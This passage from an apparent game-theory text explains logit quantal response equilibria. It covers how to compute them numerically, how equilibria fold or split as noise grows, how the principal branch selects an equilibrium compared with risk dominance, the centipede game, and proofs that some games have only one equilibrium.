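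A third approach is to minimise the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and the logit responses to them. The sum is zero only at an equilibrium, but a minimiser can stop at a local minimum where the sum is above zero. At λ = 5 the effort game has a single equilibrium, near 0.064, but a minimiser that starts at 0.9 and moves steadily downhill stops at 0.79, where the response still differs from the guess by 0.07. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, add that squaring makes the problem much more sensitive numerically, so a minimiser may have difficulty where a method that solves the equations directly does not.

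### Remedies

With one unknown, a grid search is the safest method. Goeree and colleagues describe it as a spreadsheet with a row for each value of p and a column for the logit response. An equilibrium is where the difference between the two is zero, which in practice one finds by looking for a change of sign. For the effort game at λ = 10, steps of 0.01 reveal all three equilibria. The grid must be finer than the gap between neighbouring equilibria. In the three-player version, steps of 0.1 would miss the equilibria at 0.92 and 0.96.

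Grids become impractical as the number of unknowns grows. Two players with four actions each have six free probabilities between them, so a grid with steps of 0.01 would need about a trillion points.

In larger games, the usual substitute is to run a solver from many starting points. The number needed depends on how wide a range of starting points leads to each equilibrium. In the two-player effort game at λ = 10, repeated response from a random common starting probability reaches the high-effort equilibrium about a third of the time, so ten random starts all miss it only 2 per cent of the time. With three players, only starting points above 0.92 lead there, and ten random starts all miss it 41 per cent of the time. Adding starting points near the Nash equilibria helps when λ is large and those equilibria are known.

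Damping is a remedy for cycles. Instead of replacing the old guess with the response, the solver moves only a fraction α of the way towards it:

new guess = (1 − α) × old guess + α × response.

In the matching-pennies game at λ = 2, moving Row only halfway to its logit response each round (α = 0.5) takes t from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.86, its equilibrium value. Damping changes a slope of s into 1 − α + αs, so it can shrink the large negative slope that causes the cycle here. But a slope above 1 stays above 1 however small α is, so damping never makes repeated response settle at the middle equilibrium of the effort game.

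Economists and engineers also use damping outside logit games. *From Summer to Spring* (2026), a study of the US housing market, sets α to 0.01 and notes that a larger α speeds up the iteration but may make it oscillate. Its model has only one equilibrium, so any run that converges has found it. *CorleoneGame* (2026), a software library for games in biology, uses values from 0.15 to 1 and treats damping as a rule of thumb with no general guarantee of convergence.

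Heavy damping can also make a search look finished too early. With α = 0.01, a guess that moves by only 0.00001 in a round may still be 0.001 away from the response to it. The stopping test should therefore use the difference between guess and response, not the size of the last step.

### What the software does

Gambit's *Quantal response equilibria*, a page in the manual of a free game-theory package, shows how to compute equilibria at chosen values of λ. For one matching-pennies game, it reports that Row plays the first action with probability 0.587 at λ = 1, 0.618 at λ = 2 and 0.617 at λ = 3. The program starts from uniform random choice, where the solution is known, and follows the equilibrium as λ rises instead of solving each case separately.

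This method is reliable, but it finds only the equilibria connected to that starting point. In the effort game at λ = 10, it finds only 0.0025. An older Gambit program, *gambit nfg logitdyn*, searches for equilibria that are stable under repeated noisy response at a given λ, by default from 100 random starting points. It is suited to finding 0.0025 and 0.978 but would not find 0.67.

Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, calls repeated response and other methods that solve separately at each value of λ simply wrong for fitting the model to data. Avoiding them is good advice for larger games, where a solver may find one equilibrium at one λ and a different one at the next. But the claim is too strong for a game with one or two unknowns, where a fine grid reveals equilibria that the path from uniform choice never reaches.

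Bland (2026), in *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation*, gives a way to look for the equilibria that a single path misses. He constructs a probability distribution over all possible choice probabilities, with peaks exactly at the equilibria, and draws random samples from it. His example, a version of the game of chicken, has three equilibria at λ = 1.5, in which the first player chooses Up with probability 0.18, 0.93 or 0.99. When the peaks are sharp, a single sampling run finds only one equilibrium, so Bland starts several runs from different places. If they settle on different equilibria, the standard test of whether the runs agree fails, and the user can tell that there is more than one.

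No known method does all this quickly for every large game. As λ grows, logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria, and Bland and Turocy point out that deciding whether a game has a second Nash equilibrium is NP-complete, so no fast general algorithm for it is known. Even a single round of noisy response can take a lot of computation, because every action has positive probability and a general-purpose program must average payoffs over every combination of actions. Ten players with three actions each have 59,049 combinations. In the games that experimenters usually study, the payoffs often have a regular structure that shortens the calculation. For example, in an auction where the highest bidder pays their own bid, raising a bid slightly matters only if a rival has bid the old or new amount or the bidder is already winning, so the program can calculate each bid's expected payoff by updating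 the previous bid's.

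## How equilibria disappear as noise grows

With any noise, a pure Nash equilibrium is no longer an exact equilibrium, because the logit rule gives every action a positive probability. In a finite game with small enough noise, each strict pure equilibrium, meaning one in which every player would lose by deviating alone, still has a logit equilibrium close to it. As the noise grows, that nearby equilibrium may disappear at a specific noise level, leaving no logit equilibrium similar to the original.

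In the effort game with c = 0.6, a logit equilibrium exists near the high-effort equilibrium when noise is small. Suppose each player expects the other to choose high effort with probability 0.9 or more. High effort then has an expected payoff advantage of at least 0.3, and a logit player with λ above 7.3 chooses it with probability 0.9 or more. Logit responses therefore keep the probabilities between 0.9 and 1, and Brouwer's theorem applied to that range guarantees an equilibrium inside it. The same argument works near any strict pure equilibrium of a finite game if λ is large enough. It fails for continuous strategies, where a continuum of pure equilibria can disappear at any positive noise level.

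When λ is large, the probability of a mistake is roughly exp(−λ × loss), where the loss is the payoff a player gives up by making it. At λ = 10, this gives 0.018 at the high-effort equilibrium, where a mistake loses 0.4, and 0.0025 at the low-effort equilibrium, where it loses 0.6. The exact probabilities are 0.022 and 0.0025.

### The fold in the effort game

In the crossing diagram, more noise stretches the curve (1/λ) × log(p/(1 − p)) vertically, so its upper two crossings with the line p − c move towards each other. They meet when the curve just touches the line, which requires two things at once. The slopes must be equal, and since the line has slope 1 and the curve has slope 1/(λp(1 − p)), this means

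λp(1 − p) = 1.

The heights must be equal too. Replacing 1/λ by p(1 − p) in the equation for the heights gives

c = p − p(1 − p) × log(p/(1 − p)).

For c = 0.6, the solution above one half is p = 0.824, and the slope condition gives λ = 6.89, or a noise of μ = 0.145. This noise level is a fold, where two equilibria meet and both disappear. The table shows all the equilibria as the noise passes through this level.

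| Noise μ | Precision λ | Low-effort equilibrium | Middle equilibrium | High-effort equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.671 | 0.978 |
| 0.125 | 8 | 0.009 | 0.715 | 0.937 |
| 0.143 | 7 | 0.017 | 0.785 | 0.863 |
| 0.145 | 6.89 | 0.018 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| 0.167 | 6 | 0.032 | none | none |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.134 | none | none |
| 1 | 1 | 0.467 | none | none |

Just before the fold, each player chooses high effort 82 per cent of the time and earns 0.58 on average. With slightly more noise, that equilibrium vanishes, and in the only one left each player chooses high effort 2 per cent of the time and earns 0.39.

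The high-effort equilibrium also changes faster and faster as the fold approaches. Raising μ from 0.125 to 0.143 lowers the probability of high effort from 0.937 to 0.863, and the last 0.002 before the fold lowers it to 0.824. The change speeds up because the slope of the logit response, λp(1 − p), rises toward 1. While the slope is below 1, a small drop in one player's probability of high effort causes a smaller drop in the partner's, and the drops die out. At the fold the slope reaches 1 and they no longer do.

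The noise that a high-effort equilibrium can withstand depends heavily on the cost of effort.

| Cost c | Noise μ at which high effort vanishes | Precision λ | Probability of high effort just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.182 | 5.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.145 | 6.9 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.091 | 11.0 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.051 | 19.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.021 | 48.6 | 0.98 |

At a cost of 0.9, a player who deviates when both are choosing high loses only 0.1, and the both-high equilibrium exists only if choices are about seven times as precise as it requires at a cost of 0.6.

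Adding a third player has a similar effect. High effort then has an advantage of p² − c, and the slope condition becomes 2λp²(1 − p) = 1. At c = 0.6, the fold occurs at λ = 9.7, where p is 0.94. The high-effort equilibrium disappears at a noise level of 1/λ = 0.103 with three players, compared with 0.145 with two.

### Which equilibrium survives

In a symmetric game with two actions, a simple test identifies the symmetric equilibrium that exists at every noise level. At any finite noise level, a logit player chooses each action half the time only if both have the same expected payoff. If high effort has a lower expected payoff than low effort against a partner who chooses each half the time, no equilibrium has a 0.5 probability of high effort. The equilibrium that starts at 0.5 when noise is infinite must therefore move below 0.5 and stay there as noise falls.

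In the two-player effort game, high effort has an advantage of 0.5 − c against a coin-tossing partner. As noise grows, the low-effort equilibrium therefore survives when c is above 0.5, and the high-effort equilibrium survives when c is below 0.5. At c = 0.4 the diagram is the c = 0.6 diagram flipped vertically. The fold is again at λ = 6.89, but now the low-effort and middle equilibria meet there, at p = 0.176. At λ = 4 the only equilibrium is p = 0.87.

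This contradicts a remark in the primer by Goeree and colleagues. They draw the game with a cost of 0.4 and say that at low precision only one equilibrium may remain, with the probability of high effort below 0.5. That is correct when the cost is above 0.5, but not when it is 0.4.

The intuition that noise hurts coordination holds better for larger groups. With three players, two partners who choose by coin toss both choose high effort only a quarter of the time, so the low-effort equilibrium survives whenever c is above 0.25. At c = 0.4, adding a third player therefore changes which equilibrium disappears. The low-effort equilibrium disappears with two players when λ falls below 6.9, while the high-effort equilibrium disappears with three players when λ falls below 5.3.

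### Pitchforks

At c = 0.5, both effort levels have the same expected payoff against an opponent who chooses each with equal probability, so p = 0.5 is an equilibrium at every noise level. The other two equilibria are equally far from 0.5, at 0.145 and 0.855 when λ = 5, and at 0.366 and 0.634 when λ = 4.1. At λ = 4 they merge with the middle equilibrium, which survives. This is a pitchfork bifurcation. In a group that starts at the high-effort equilibrium, the share choosing high effort falls smoothly to 50 per cent as the noise rises, without the jump that occurs at a fold.

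A pitchfork requires exactly balanced payoffs. If the cost is 0.51 instead of 0.5, the equilibrium that survives high noise leads smoothly to low effort as λ rises, and the other two meet in a fold at λ = 4.42, where p is 0.65. This small change raises the critical precision by about 10% and makes effort drop suddenly, rather than decline smoothly, as noise grows. Real players' payoffs are always slightly out of balance, so folds are the normal case.

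Symmetry between the players can also produce a pitchfork, as in the battle of the sexes game that Goeree and colleagues take from an experiment by Russell Cooper and others. Each of two players either insists or yields. If one insists and the other yields, the first earns 6 and the second earns 2. Otherwise both earn nothing. The game has two pure Nash equilibria, in which one player insists and the other yields, and a mixed equilibrium in which each player yields with probability 0.25.

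If the other player yields with probability q, yielding pays 2(1 − q) and insisting pays 6q, so yielding has an advantage of 2 − 8q. The logit equations are

p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(2 − 8q))) and q = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(2 − 8p))).

There is always one equilibrium with p = q. If one player yields slightly more often than in this equilibrium, the other yields less often, and the second change is 8λp(1 − p) times the size of the first. The first player's response to that change is multiplied by the same factor again. An unequal equilibrium can therefore exist right next to the equal one only if the factor is 1. Solving 8λp(1 − p) = 1 together with the equation for the equal equilibrium shows that unequal equilibria split off at p = 0.372 and λ = 0.535, a noise of about 1.87.

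| Precision λ | Equal equilibrium | Unequal equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.39 each | none |
| 0.535 | 0.37 each | merge with the equal one |
| 0.6 | 0.37 each | 0.63 and 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.34 each | 0.88 and 0.007 |
| Infinite (Nash) | 0.25 each | 1 and 0 |

The critical noise of 1.87 is nearly as large as the 2 that a player earns by yielding. In the experiment, subjects yielded 37 per cent of the time, which matches a logit equilibrium with a precision λ of about 0.55. Unequal equilibria also exist at that precision, but the experimenters matched players at random and let them send no messages, so a pair had no way to reach one by settling who would yield.

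### What remains as noise vanishes

McKelvey and Palfrey showed that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as noise vanishes. To see why, suppose that in the limit one action's payoff is lower than another's by d. The odds of choosing the worse action over the better one are about exp(−λd), which goes to zero as λ grows, so the worse action has probability zero in the limit.

Some Nash equilibria have no logit equilibria near them, however small the noise. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, gives an example based on a public goods game with punishment. One player can pay 1 to give the other 2. The other can adopt a policy of punishing a refusal, which reduces the refuser's payoff by 4 and the punisher's by 1. Giving is a best response if the receiver punishes refusals with a probability of at least a quarter. If the giver always gives, the receiver never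 has to punish, so every punishment probability is equally good for the receiver. Always giving, combined with any punishment probability from a quarter to 1, is therefore a Nash equilibrium. So is never giving and never punishing.

With noise, the giver sometimes refuses, so punishing is always slightly worse than not punishing. A logit receiver therefore punishes less than half the time at every noise level, and logit equilibria cannot approach a Nash equilibrium in which the receiver always punishes. Zhang finds that logit equilibria approach only two of the whole range of equilibria with giving, one where the receiver punishes with probability 1/2 and one where the probability is 1/4.

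### The principal branch

As λ changes, the logit equilibria of a game trace out curves called branches. The principal branch starts at uniform random choice when λ = 0. For almost all finite games, it leads without splitting to a single Nash equilibrium as λ goes to infinity, even if the game has several. The exceptions include games with exactly balanced payoffs, such as the effort game with c = 0.5, where the principal branch divides into three at the pitchfork.

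At sufficiently high noise a finite game has only one logit equilibrium, so only the principal branch continues to λ = 0. Bland and Turocy describe every other branch as a curve that connects two Nash equilibria and turns at least once at a finite λ. Such a turning point is called a fold. In the effort game with c = 0.6, λ falls along one such curve from the both-high equilibrium to a fold at λ = 6.89, then rises again toward the mixed equilibrium. In almost every finite game, then, each equilibrium off the principal branch disappears once noise passes some level.

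The principal branch may turn back towards lower λ before it continues to λ = infinity, although for logit it can do so only a finite number of times. It also need not move steadily towards the Nash equilibrium where it ends. In the punishment game it ends at never giving and never punishing, but the probability of giving first rises from 0.5 at λ = 0 to 0.70 at λ = 1.75, then falls to below 0.10 at λ = 3. Giving is the better action while the receiver's choices are noisy enough to include a good deal of punishment. If the punishment costs the refuser 5 instead of 4, the principal branch ends at giving.

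### Risk dominance and where the branch ends

Risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed, is the best known of the other ways to choose between equilibria. In a game with two players, two actions each and two strict pure equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. In the effort game the products are (1 − c)² for both-high and c² for both-low, so when c is above 0.5, low effort is risk-dominant and the principal branch also ends at low effort.

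*A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (Turocy, 2005) concluded that the principal branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-by-two games generally. This holds in symmetric games, but *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2016) shows that it fails in some asymmetric ones. Zhang traces the error to a step in Turocy's proof that used a stronger condition than risk dominance.

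Restated in terms of deviation losses, Zhang's theorem is that the principal branch ends at an equilibrium if it has both the larger product and the larger sum of losses. If one equilibrium has the larger product and the other has the larger sum, the outcome depends on the size of the difference and slightly on the type of noise. For one type, which goes back to Harsanyi, the exact rule is that the branch ends at the equilibrium with the larger sum of square roots of losses. Zhang calculates the boundary between the two outcomes for logit and four other types of noise and finds that it hardly changes between them.

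The game below is one in which the rules conflict.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays B | 0, 0 | 15, 1 |

| | Both A | Both B |
|---|---|---|
| Product of losses (risk dominance) | 16 | 15 |
| Sum of losses | 8 | 16 |
| Sum of square roots | 4 | 4.87 |

Risk dominance favours A, but the principal branch goes to B. At λ = 0.1, Row plays A with probability 0.38 and Column plays A with probability 0.52. At λ = 0.3, the probabilities are 0.15 and 0.48. Row has far more at stake, so Row settles on B while Column is still choosing almost evenly, and Column then follows. When both players have the same noise, the one with larger payoffs has more influence on where the branch ends, which the product of losses used in risk dominance does not capture. Zhang shows that when one player's payoffs are tiny by comparison, they have no effect on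 which equilibrium is selected.

Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, reach essentially the same result without assuming logit. They require only that noisy responses be regular, depend on payoff differences, and treat all players alike and all actions alike. Under certain conditions on the payoffs, the equilibria that such responses allow connect uniform random choice to just one Nash equilibrium, which must be the one logit selects.

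With more than two actions, it can be harder to guess which equilibrium is selected. Zhang gives a symmetric three-action game. The table shows one player's payoffs.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A is the best response whenever the partner plays A at least half the time, a property that extends risk dominance to larger games. But the principal branch leads to B. C is the best response to uniform random choice, so it becomes more common at first as noise falls from infinity. A earns only 2 against C, so its probability falls toward zero, and B is risk-dominant between the remaining two actions.

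Adding a dominated action, one that is always worse than some other action, can also change where the principal branch ends. In a symmetric game where A yields 5 against A and 2 against B, and B yields 1 against A and 4 against B, the branch ends at A. Zhang adds an action C that is worse than B whatever the partner does. Against C, A yields 0 and B yields 7. Players who choose almost at random play C about a third of the time, which makes B the best action, so the branch now ends at B. Zhang proves that in any symmetric two-player game, adding one suitably chosen dominated action can make the branch end at any strict symmetric equilibrium.

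This is a serious objection to using the principal branch as a theory of what perfectly rational players should do, since they would ignore the extra action. The objection is weaker if the branch is meant to describe how people actually play. Zhang cites experiments by Cooper and others in which dominated actions influenced which equilibrium subjects reached, even though no equilibrium uses those actions.

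### Following a branch through a fold

Repeated response and other methods that treat λ as fixed have trouble near a fold, where two solutions lie close together and neither exists on the other side. Path-following methods avoid this by treating λ as one more unknown and moving along the curve itself. For the effort game, differentiating the logarithmic equation shows how λ and p change together along a branch:

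[change in λ] : [change in p] = 1 − λp(1 − p) : p(1 − p)(p − c).

A method that increases λ in fixed steps has to divide by 1 − λp(1 − p), which is zero at the fold. A path-following method avoids this division by moving p and λ in proportion to the numerator and denominator of dp/dλ. At the fold, the change in λ is zero while p keeps changing, so the path turns back.

Gambit follows the principal branch with a predictor-corrector method based on Turocy's paper. The predictor takes a step in the curve's current direction, and the corrector uses Newton's method to return to the curve. In the effort game with c = 0.6, the path starts at λ = 0 and p = 0.5, where p falls by 0.025 per unit of λ. A step to λ = 1 predicts p = 0.475, and one round of Newton's method corrects this to 0.467, the equilibrium value to three decimals. Gambit adapts the step length to the shape of the curve and takes longer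 steps once λ is large and the probabilities have nearly settled. It stops when no player could gain more than a small fraction of the game's payoff range by changing action.

Following a different branch requires a starting point on it. One way to find one is to choose a large λ and start close to a pure Nash equilibrium, where the probabilities of mistakes are almost exactly exp(−λ × loss). In the effort game, following the high-effort branch down from λ = 20 leads to the fold at λ = 6.89 and then back up along the middle equilibrium. Following a branch to its turning point gives the critical noise without solving the tangency equations, and is the practical way to find folds in larger games.

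Turocy compares the principal branch with Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure, in which players start with a shared guess about how everyone will act and gradually replace it with the others' actual strategies, while the analyst follows the resulting equilibrium. Along the principal branch, players instead become better at telling payoffs apart. The two procedures are similar in form but can end at different equilibria, since the tracing procedure always finds the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-by-two games.

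In games with several moves, a complete plan must specify an action for every situation a player might face, so the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game. Hou (2026), in *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games via a Sequence-Form Variant*, instead uses sequences of actions, whose number grows only in proportion to the size of the game. Hou weights payoffs by 1 − t and entropy by t, so the noise is μ = t/(1 − t). The path from infinite noise to none then runs from t = 1 to t = 0, and it may start from any initial point, not only uniform choice.

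### Raising the noise and lowering it again

Folds make the effect of noise depend on history, a dependence called hysteresis. Suppose a large group plays the effort game with c = 0.6 in random pairs, and each person responds noisily to what others have recently done. The group starts at μ = 0.1 with people choosing high effort 98 per cent of the time. As the noise rises to 0.145, this rate falls to 82 per cent, and slightly beyond that it collapses towards 2 per cent. If the noise then returns to 0.1, the group stays on the low-effort branch and the rate falls further, to 0.25 per cent.

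At μ = 0.1 the high-effort equilibrium exists again, but the group would return to it only if something pushed the share choosing high effort above 67 per cent, the middle equilibrium. A temporary drop in the cost of effort could do this. With μ held at 0.1, the low-effort equilibrium disappears in a separate fold when the cost falls below 0.32, and the group then moves to high effort. It stays there until the cost rises above 0.68. Between those two costs, the group's behaviour depends on where it was before.

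These predictions assume that people adjust step by step from their current behaviour, which the definition of equilibrium does not require. *Stability of mixed-strategy-based iterative logit quantal response dynamics in game theory* makes this assumption explicit by modelling the logit response as a process over time. It calls an equilibrium stable if the process can settle there and unstable otherwise. The middle equilibrium of the effort game is unstable, so it acts as a boundary between the other two.

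In a finite population, chance can also carry the group across that boundary, though this may take a very long time. Staudigl (2012), in *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games*, studies two populations whose members revise their actions one at a time. Moving from one equilibrium to the other requires a run of mistakes, and under logit a mistake is less likely the more payoff it loses. When noise is small, the switch happens sooner if the total payoff loss along the path is smaller.

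In the effort game with c = 0.6 and populations of equal size, leaving low effort requires 60 per cent of one population to switch to high effort at a loss of 0.6 each, for a total of 0.36. The other population's best response is then high effort. Leaving high effort requires 40 per cent of one population to switch to low effort at a loss of 0.4 each, for a total of 0.16. Because this total is much smaller, with little noise a large population eventually spends almost all its time at low effort. If the noise is small, though, this may take far longer than any experiment, and the group's history is then a better guide to its behaviour.

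### The centipede game

Noise can move an equilibrium a long way without removing it. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles both shares and gives the other player the same choice. The table shows the four-stage version that McKelvey and Palfrey used in 1992, with payoffs in cents.

| Game ends with | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
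|---|---|---|
| Player 1 taking at stage 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Player 2 taking at stage 2 | 20 | 80 |
| Player 1 taking at stage 3 | 160 | 40 |
| Player 2 taking at stage 4 | 80 | 320 |
| Player 2 passing at stage 4 | 640 | 160 |

Player 2 does better by taking at stage 4, so player 1 should take at stage 3, and so on back to the start. Player 1 takes at the first stage in every Nash equilibrium, but only 7 per cent of first players did so in the experiment.

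McKelvey and Palfrey extended their model to games with several moves in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). They treat each decision as if it were made by a separate noisy player who knows that later decisions will be noisy too. The centipede game can be solved backwards from the last stage, and each stage has one solution given the later ones. The game therefore has a single equilibrium at every noise level, and no fold is possible.

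Goeree and colleagues trace this equilibrium with the power rule instead of logit. At stage 4 the probability of taking is 320^k/(320^k + 160^k), where k is the exponent. That probability determines player 1's expected payoff from passing at stage 3, and so on back to the first stage. The table gives the probability of taking at each stage.

| Exponent k | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
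| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Observed | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The probability of taking moves steadily towards the Nash equilibrium only at the last stage. At stage 1, greater precision at first makes taking much rarer, and taking becomes common again only when k is well above 3. While later players still pass by mistake fairly often, passing early is the better choice because the pot may grow to several dollars, so a more precise first player passes more often. Once later players hardly ever pass by mistake, the first player does better to take, as backward induction predicts. The logit rule produces the same dip. With payoffs in dollars, the probability of taking at stage 1 falls from 0.50 at λ = 0 to 0.24 at λ = 2, then rises to 0.85 at λ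 = 10.

Economists had previously explained the passing in this experiment by assuming some players were altruists. The 1998 model explains it with selfish players who make mistakes and expect others to make them.

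## Proving that a finite game has only one logit equilibrium

Two kinds of proof can show that a finite game has only one logit equilibrium. The first shows that each player's choice probabilities change too little in response to the others' for there to be more than one equilibrium. It works in any finite game if there is enough noise. The second supposes there are two equilibria and shows that the distance between them must be zero. It works at every noise level, but only for certain payoffs. Neither a numerical search nor the principal branch can rule out further equilibria.

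### Responses that are too flat

With two actions, the slope of the logit response is λP(1 − P), where P is the probability of the action. The product P(1 − P) is largest at P = 0.5, where it equals 1/4, so the slope is at most λ/4.

Let s₁ be the amount by which player 1's payoff advantage changes when player 2's probability goes from 0 to 1, and define s₂ in the same way for player 2. Suppose the game has two equilibria, and the players' probabilities differ between them by δ₁ and δ₂. Each player's probability is a response to the other's, so

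δ₁ ≤ (λs₁/4) × δ₂ and δ₂ ≤ (λs₂/4) × δ₁.

Together these give δ₁ ≤ (λ/4)² × s₁s₂ × δ₁. If λ is below 4/√(s₁s₂), the factor in front of δ₁ is less than 1, so δ₁ must be zero. Then δ₂ is also zero, so the two equilibria are the same. A map that shrinks distances in this way is called a contraction.

In the effort game, s₁ = s₂ = 1, so there is only one equilibrium when λ is below 4. Repeated response then converges to it from any starting point, because each round multiplies the error by at most λ/4. The table compares this guarantee with the true thresholds in games from earlier sections.

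| Game | s₁ and s₂ | Guaranteed unique below | Actually unique below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort game, c = 0.5 | 1 and 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 4 |
| Effort game, c = 0.6 | 1 and 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 6.9 |
| Effort game, c = 0.9 | 1 and 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 48.6 |
| Battle of the sexes | 8 and 8 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.535 |
| Matching pennies (payoffs 10, 1, 1, 2) | 10 and 2 | λ = 0.89 | every λ |

This condition is sufficient for uniqueness but often much stricter than necessary. It uses the maximum slope of the logit curve, which occurs at P = 0.5, while the high-effort equilibrium at c = 0.9 lies near P = 1, where the curve is much flatter. It also uses only the size of the slopes and not their signs, although the responses in matching pennies cross only once because they slope in opposite directions.

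Even so, a rough guarantee is often enough. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, the other player's action changes the advantage of defecting by only 1, so the equilibrium found there at λ = 0.4 is the only one.

The argument extends to any number of players and actions. Let δ now be the amount of probability that has to move to turn a player's choice probabilities at one equilibrium into those at the other. Let s(i, j) be the most that player j can change the payoff difference between any two of player i's actions by switching action. The factor λ/4 stays the same, and there is one equilibrium if

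λ × [sum of s(i, j) over the other players j] < 4 for every player i.

This sum usually grows with the number of players. In the three-player effort game it is 2, so the guarantee holds only for λ below 2. The fold condition for that game, 2λp²(1 − p) = 1, has no solution for λ below about 3.4, whatever the cost of effort.

### Closing in from both sides

A different calculation covers the gap between λ = 4 and λ = 6.9 in the effort game. The partner's probability of high effort lies between 0 and 1, so at λ = 5 and c = 0.6 the logit response lies between 0.047 and 0.881. Both players know this, so the response must lie between 0.059 and 0.803. Repeating this step narrows the range further, and after fifteen rounds both limits are at 0.064, so there cannot be a second equilibrium. At λ = 10 the limits stop at 0.0025 and 0.978, which are the game's lowest and highest equilibria.

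In games like this one, where more high effort by one player always makes high effort more attractive to the others, the upper and lower limits meet exactly when the equilibrium is unique. In other games, they may stay apart even when it is unique. Liu and Maccheroni (2023), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, use the limits to study what players could work out by reasoning alone if each knows how the others' payoff shocks are distributed and that the others choose the action that looks best to them. In a symmetric matching-pennies game with shocks spread evenly between −2 and 2, the lower limit on each action's probability rises from 0 to 9/32 and eventually to 1/2, which is the equilibrium. In an asymmetric version with λ = 5, the lower limits stay almost at 0, although the game has only one equilibrium. Players therefore can't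 always reason their way to an equilibrium, even when it is unique.

### Measuring the distance between two equilibria

The second proof uses relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The relative entropy of p from q is

D(p, q) = [sum of p(a) × log(p(a)/q(a)) over all actions a].

It is zero if p and q are the same and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order. If p chooses high effort with probability 0.83 and q with probability 0.5, then D(p, q) is 0.24 and D(q, p) is 0.29. Adding the two directions gives a simpler formula,

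D(p, q) + D(q, p) = [sum of (p(a) − q(a)) × (log p(a) − log q(a))].

No term in this sum can be negative, because the logarithm rises with its argument and the two brackets therefore have the same sign.

Ma uses this sum in a short uniqueness proof. Let p and q be two logit equilibria of the same game, and let π(a; p) be a player's expected payoff from action a when everyone else follows p.

1. By the logit rule, μ log p(a) equals π(a; p) plus a number that is the same for all of the player's actions. The same holds for q.
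2. Subtracting one from the other, μ(log p(a) − log q(a)) equals π(a; p) − π(a; q) plus a constant.
3. Multiply both sides by p(a) − q(a) and add up over the player's actions. The constant drops out, because p and q both sum to 1 and their differences sum to 0.
4. Add up over the players. The result is

μ × [sum over players of D(p, q) + D(q, p)] = [sum over players and actions of (p(a) − q(a)) × (π(a; p) − π(a; q))].

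The left side is positive unless p and q are identical. If the payoffs make the right side zero or negative for every p and q, the game cannot have two different equilibria at any positive noise level.

In the effort game, the right side is positive. If the players' probabilities of high effort differ by δ₁ and δ₂ between the two equilibria, the right side equals 2δ₁δ₂. For the lowest and highest equilibria at λ = 10, both sides of the equation equal 1.90, so the two equilibria can coexist.

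In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so Row's and Column's parts of the right side add up to zero. Every finite two-player zero-sum game therefore has exactly one logit equilibrium at each positive noise level.

The matching-pennies game in the table is not zero-sum, but a small change to the proof covers it. Row's advantage from playing Top is 9 − 10r, and Column's advantage from playing Right is 2t − 1. If t and r differ by δ₁ and δ₂ between two equilibria, Row contributes −10δ₁δ₂ to the right side and Column contributes 2δ₁δ₂. Step 3 gives a separate equation for each player, so we can multiply Column's by 5 before adding them, which makes the right side zero. Similar weights work in every two-by-two game in which one player wants to match and the other to mismatch, even if the players have different noise levels.

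A zero-sum game can have many Nash equilibria but only one logit equilibrium. For example, if every payoff is zero, any choice probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, but logit players choose uniformly at random.

### Networks whose payoffs sum to zero

Ma proves the result for a larger class of games, in which players sit on a network and each plays a two-player game with every neighbour. A player uses the same action against all neighbours and earns the sum of the payoffs. All the players' payoffs together must sum to zero, but the payoffs in each two-player game need not. For example, one of player 2's actions might raise player 1's payoff by 1 and lower player 3's by 1. This transfer keeps player 2's games with players 1 and 3 from summing to zero, but it does not change the three players' total.

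To see why the right side is still zero, let every player follow p with weight 1 − θ and q with weight θ. Each payoff depends on only two players at a time, so the total payoff is

(1 − θ)² × [total at p] + θ² × [total at q] + θ(1 − θ) × [cross terms],

where the cross terms are the players' payoffs when one player follows p and everyone else q, or the reverse. The total is zero for every θ, including 0 and 1, so the cross terms must sum to zero too. The right side of the identity is the total at p plus the total at q minus the cross terms, and is therefore zero.

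Without the restriction to pairs, a zero-sum game can have several logit equilibria. For example, we can give the effort game a bystander who makes no choices and receives minus the sum of the two players' payoffs. The three payoffs then sum to zero, but the two players behave as before and still have three equilibria at λ = 10. The bystander's payoff depends on the two players' joint choices, so it is not a sum of payoffs from pair games.

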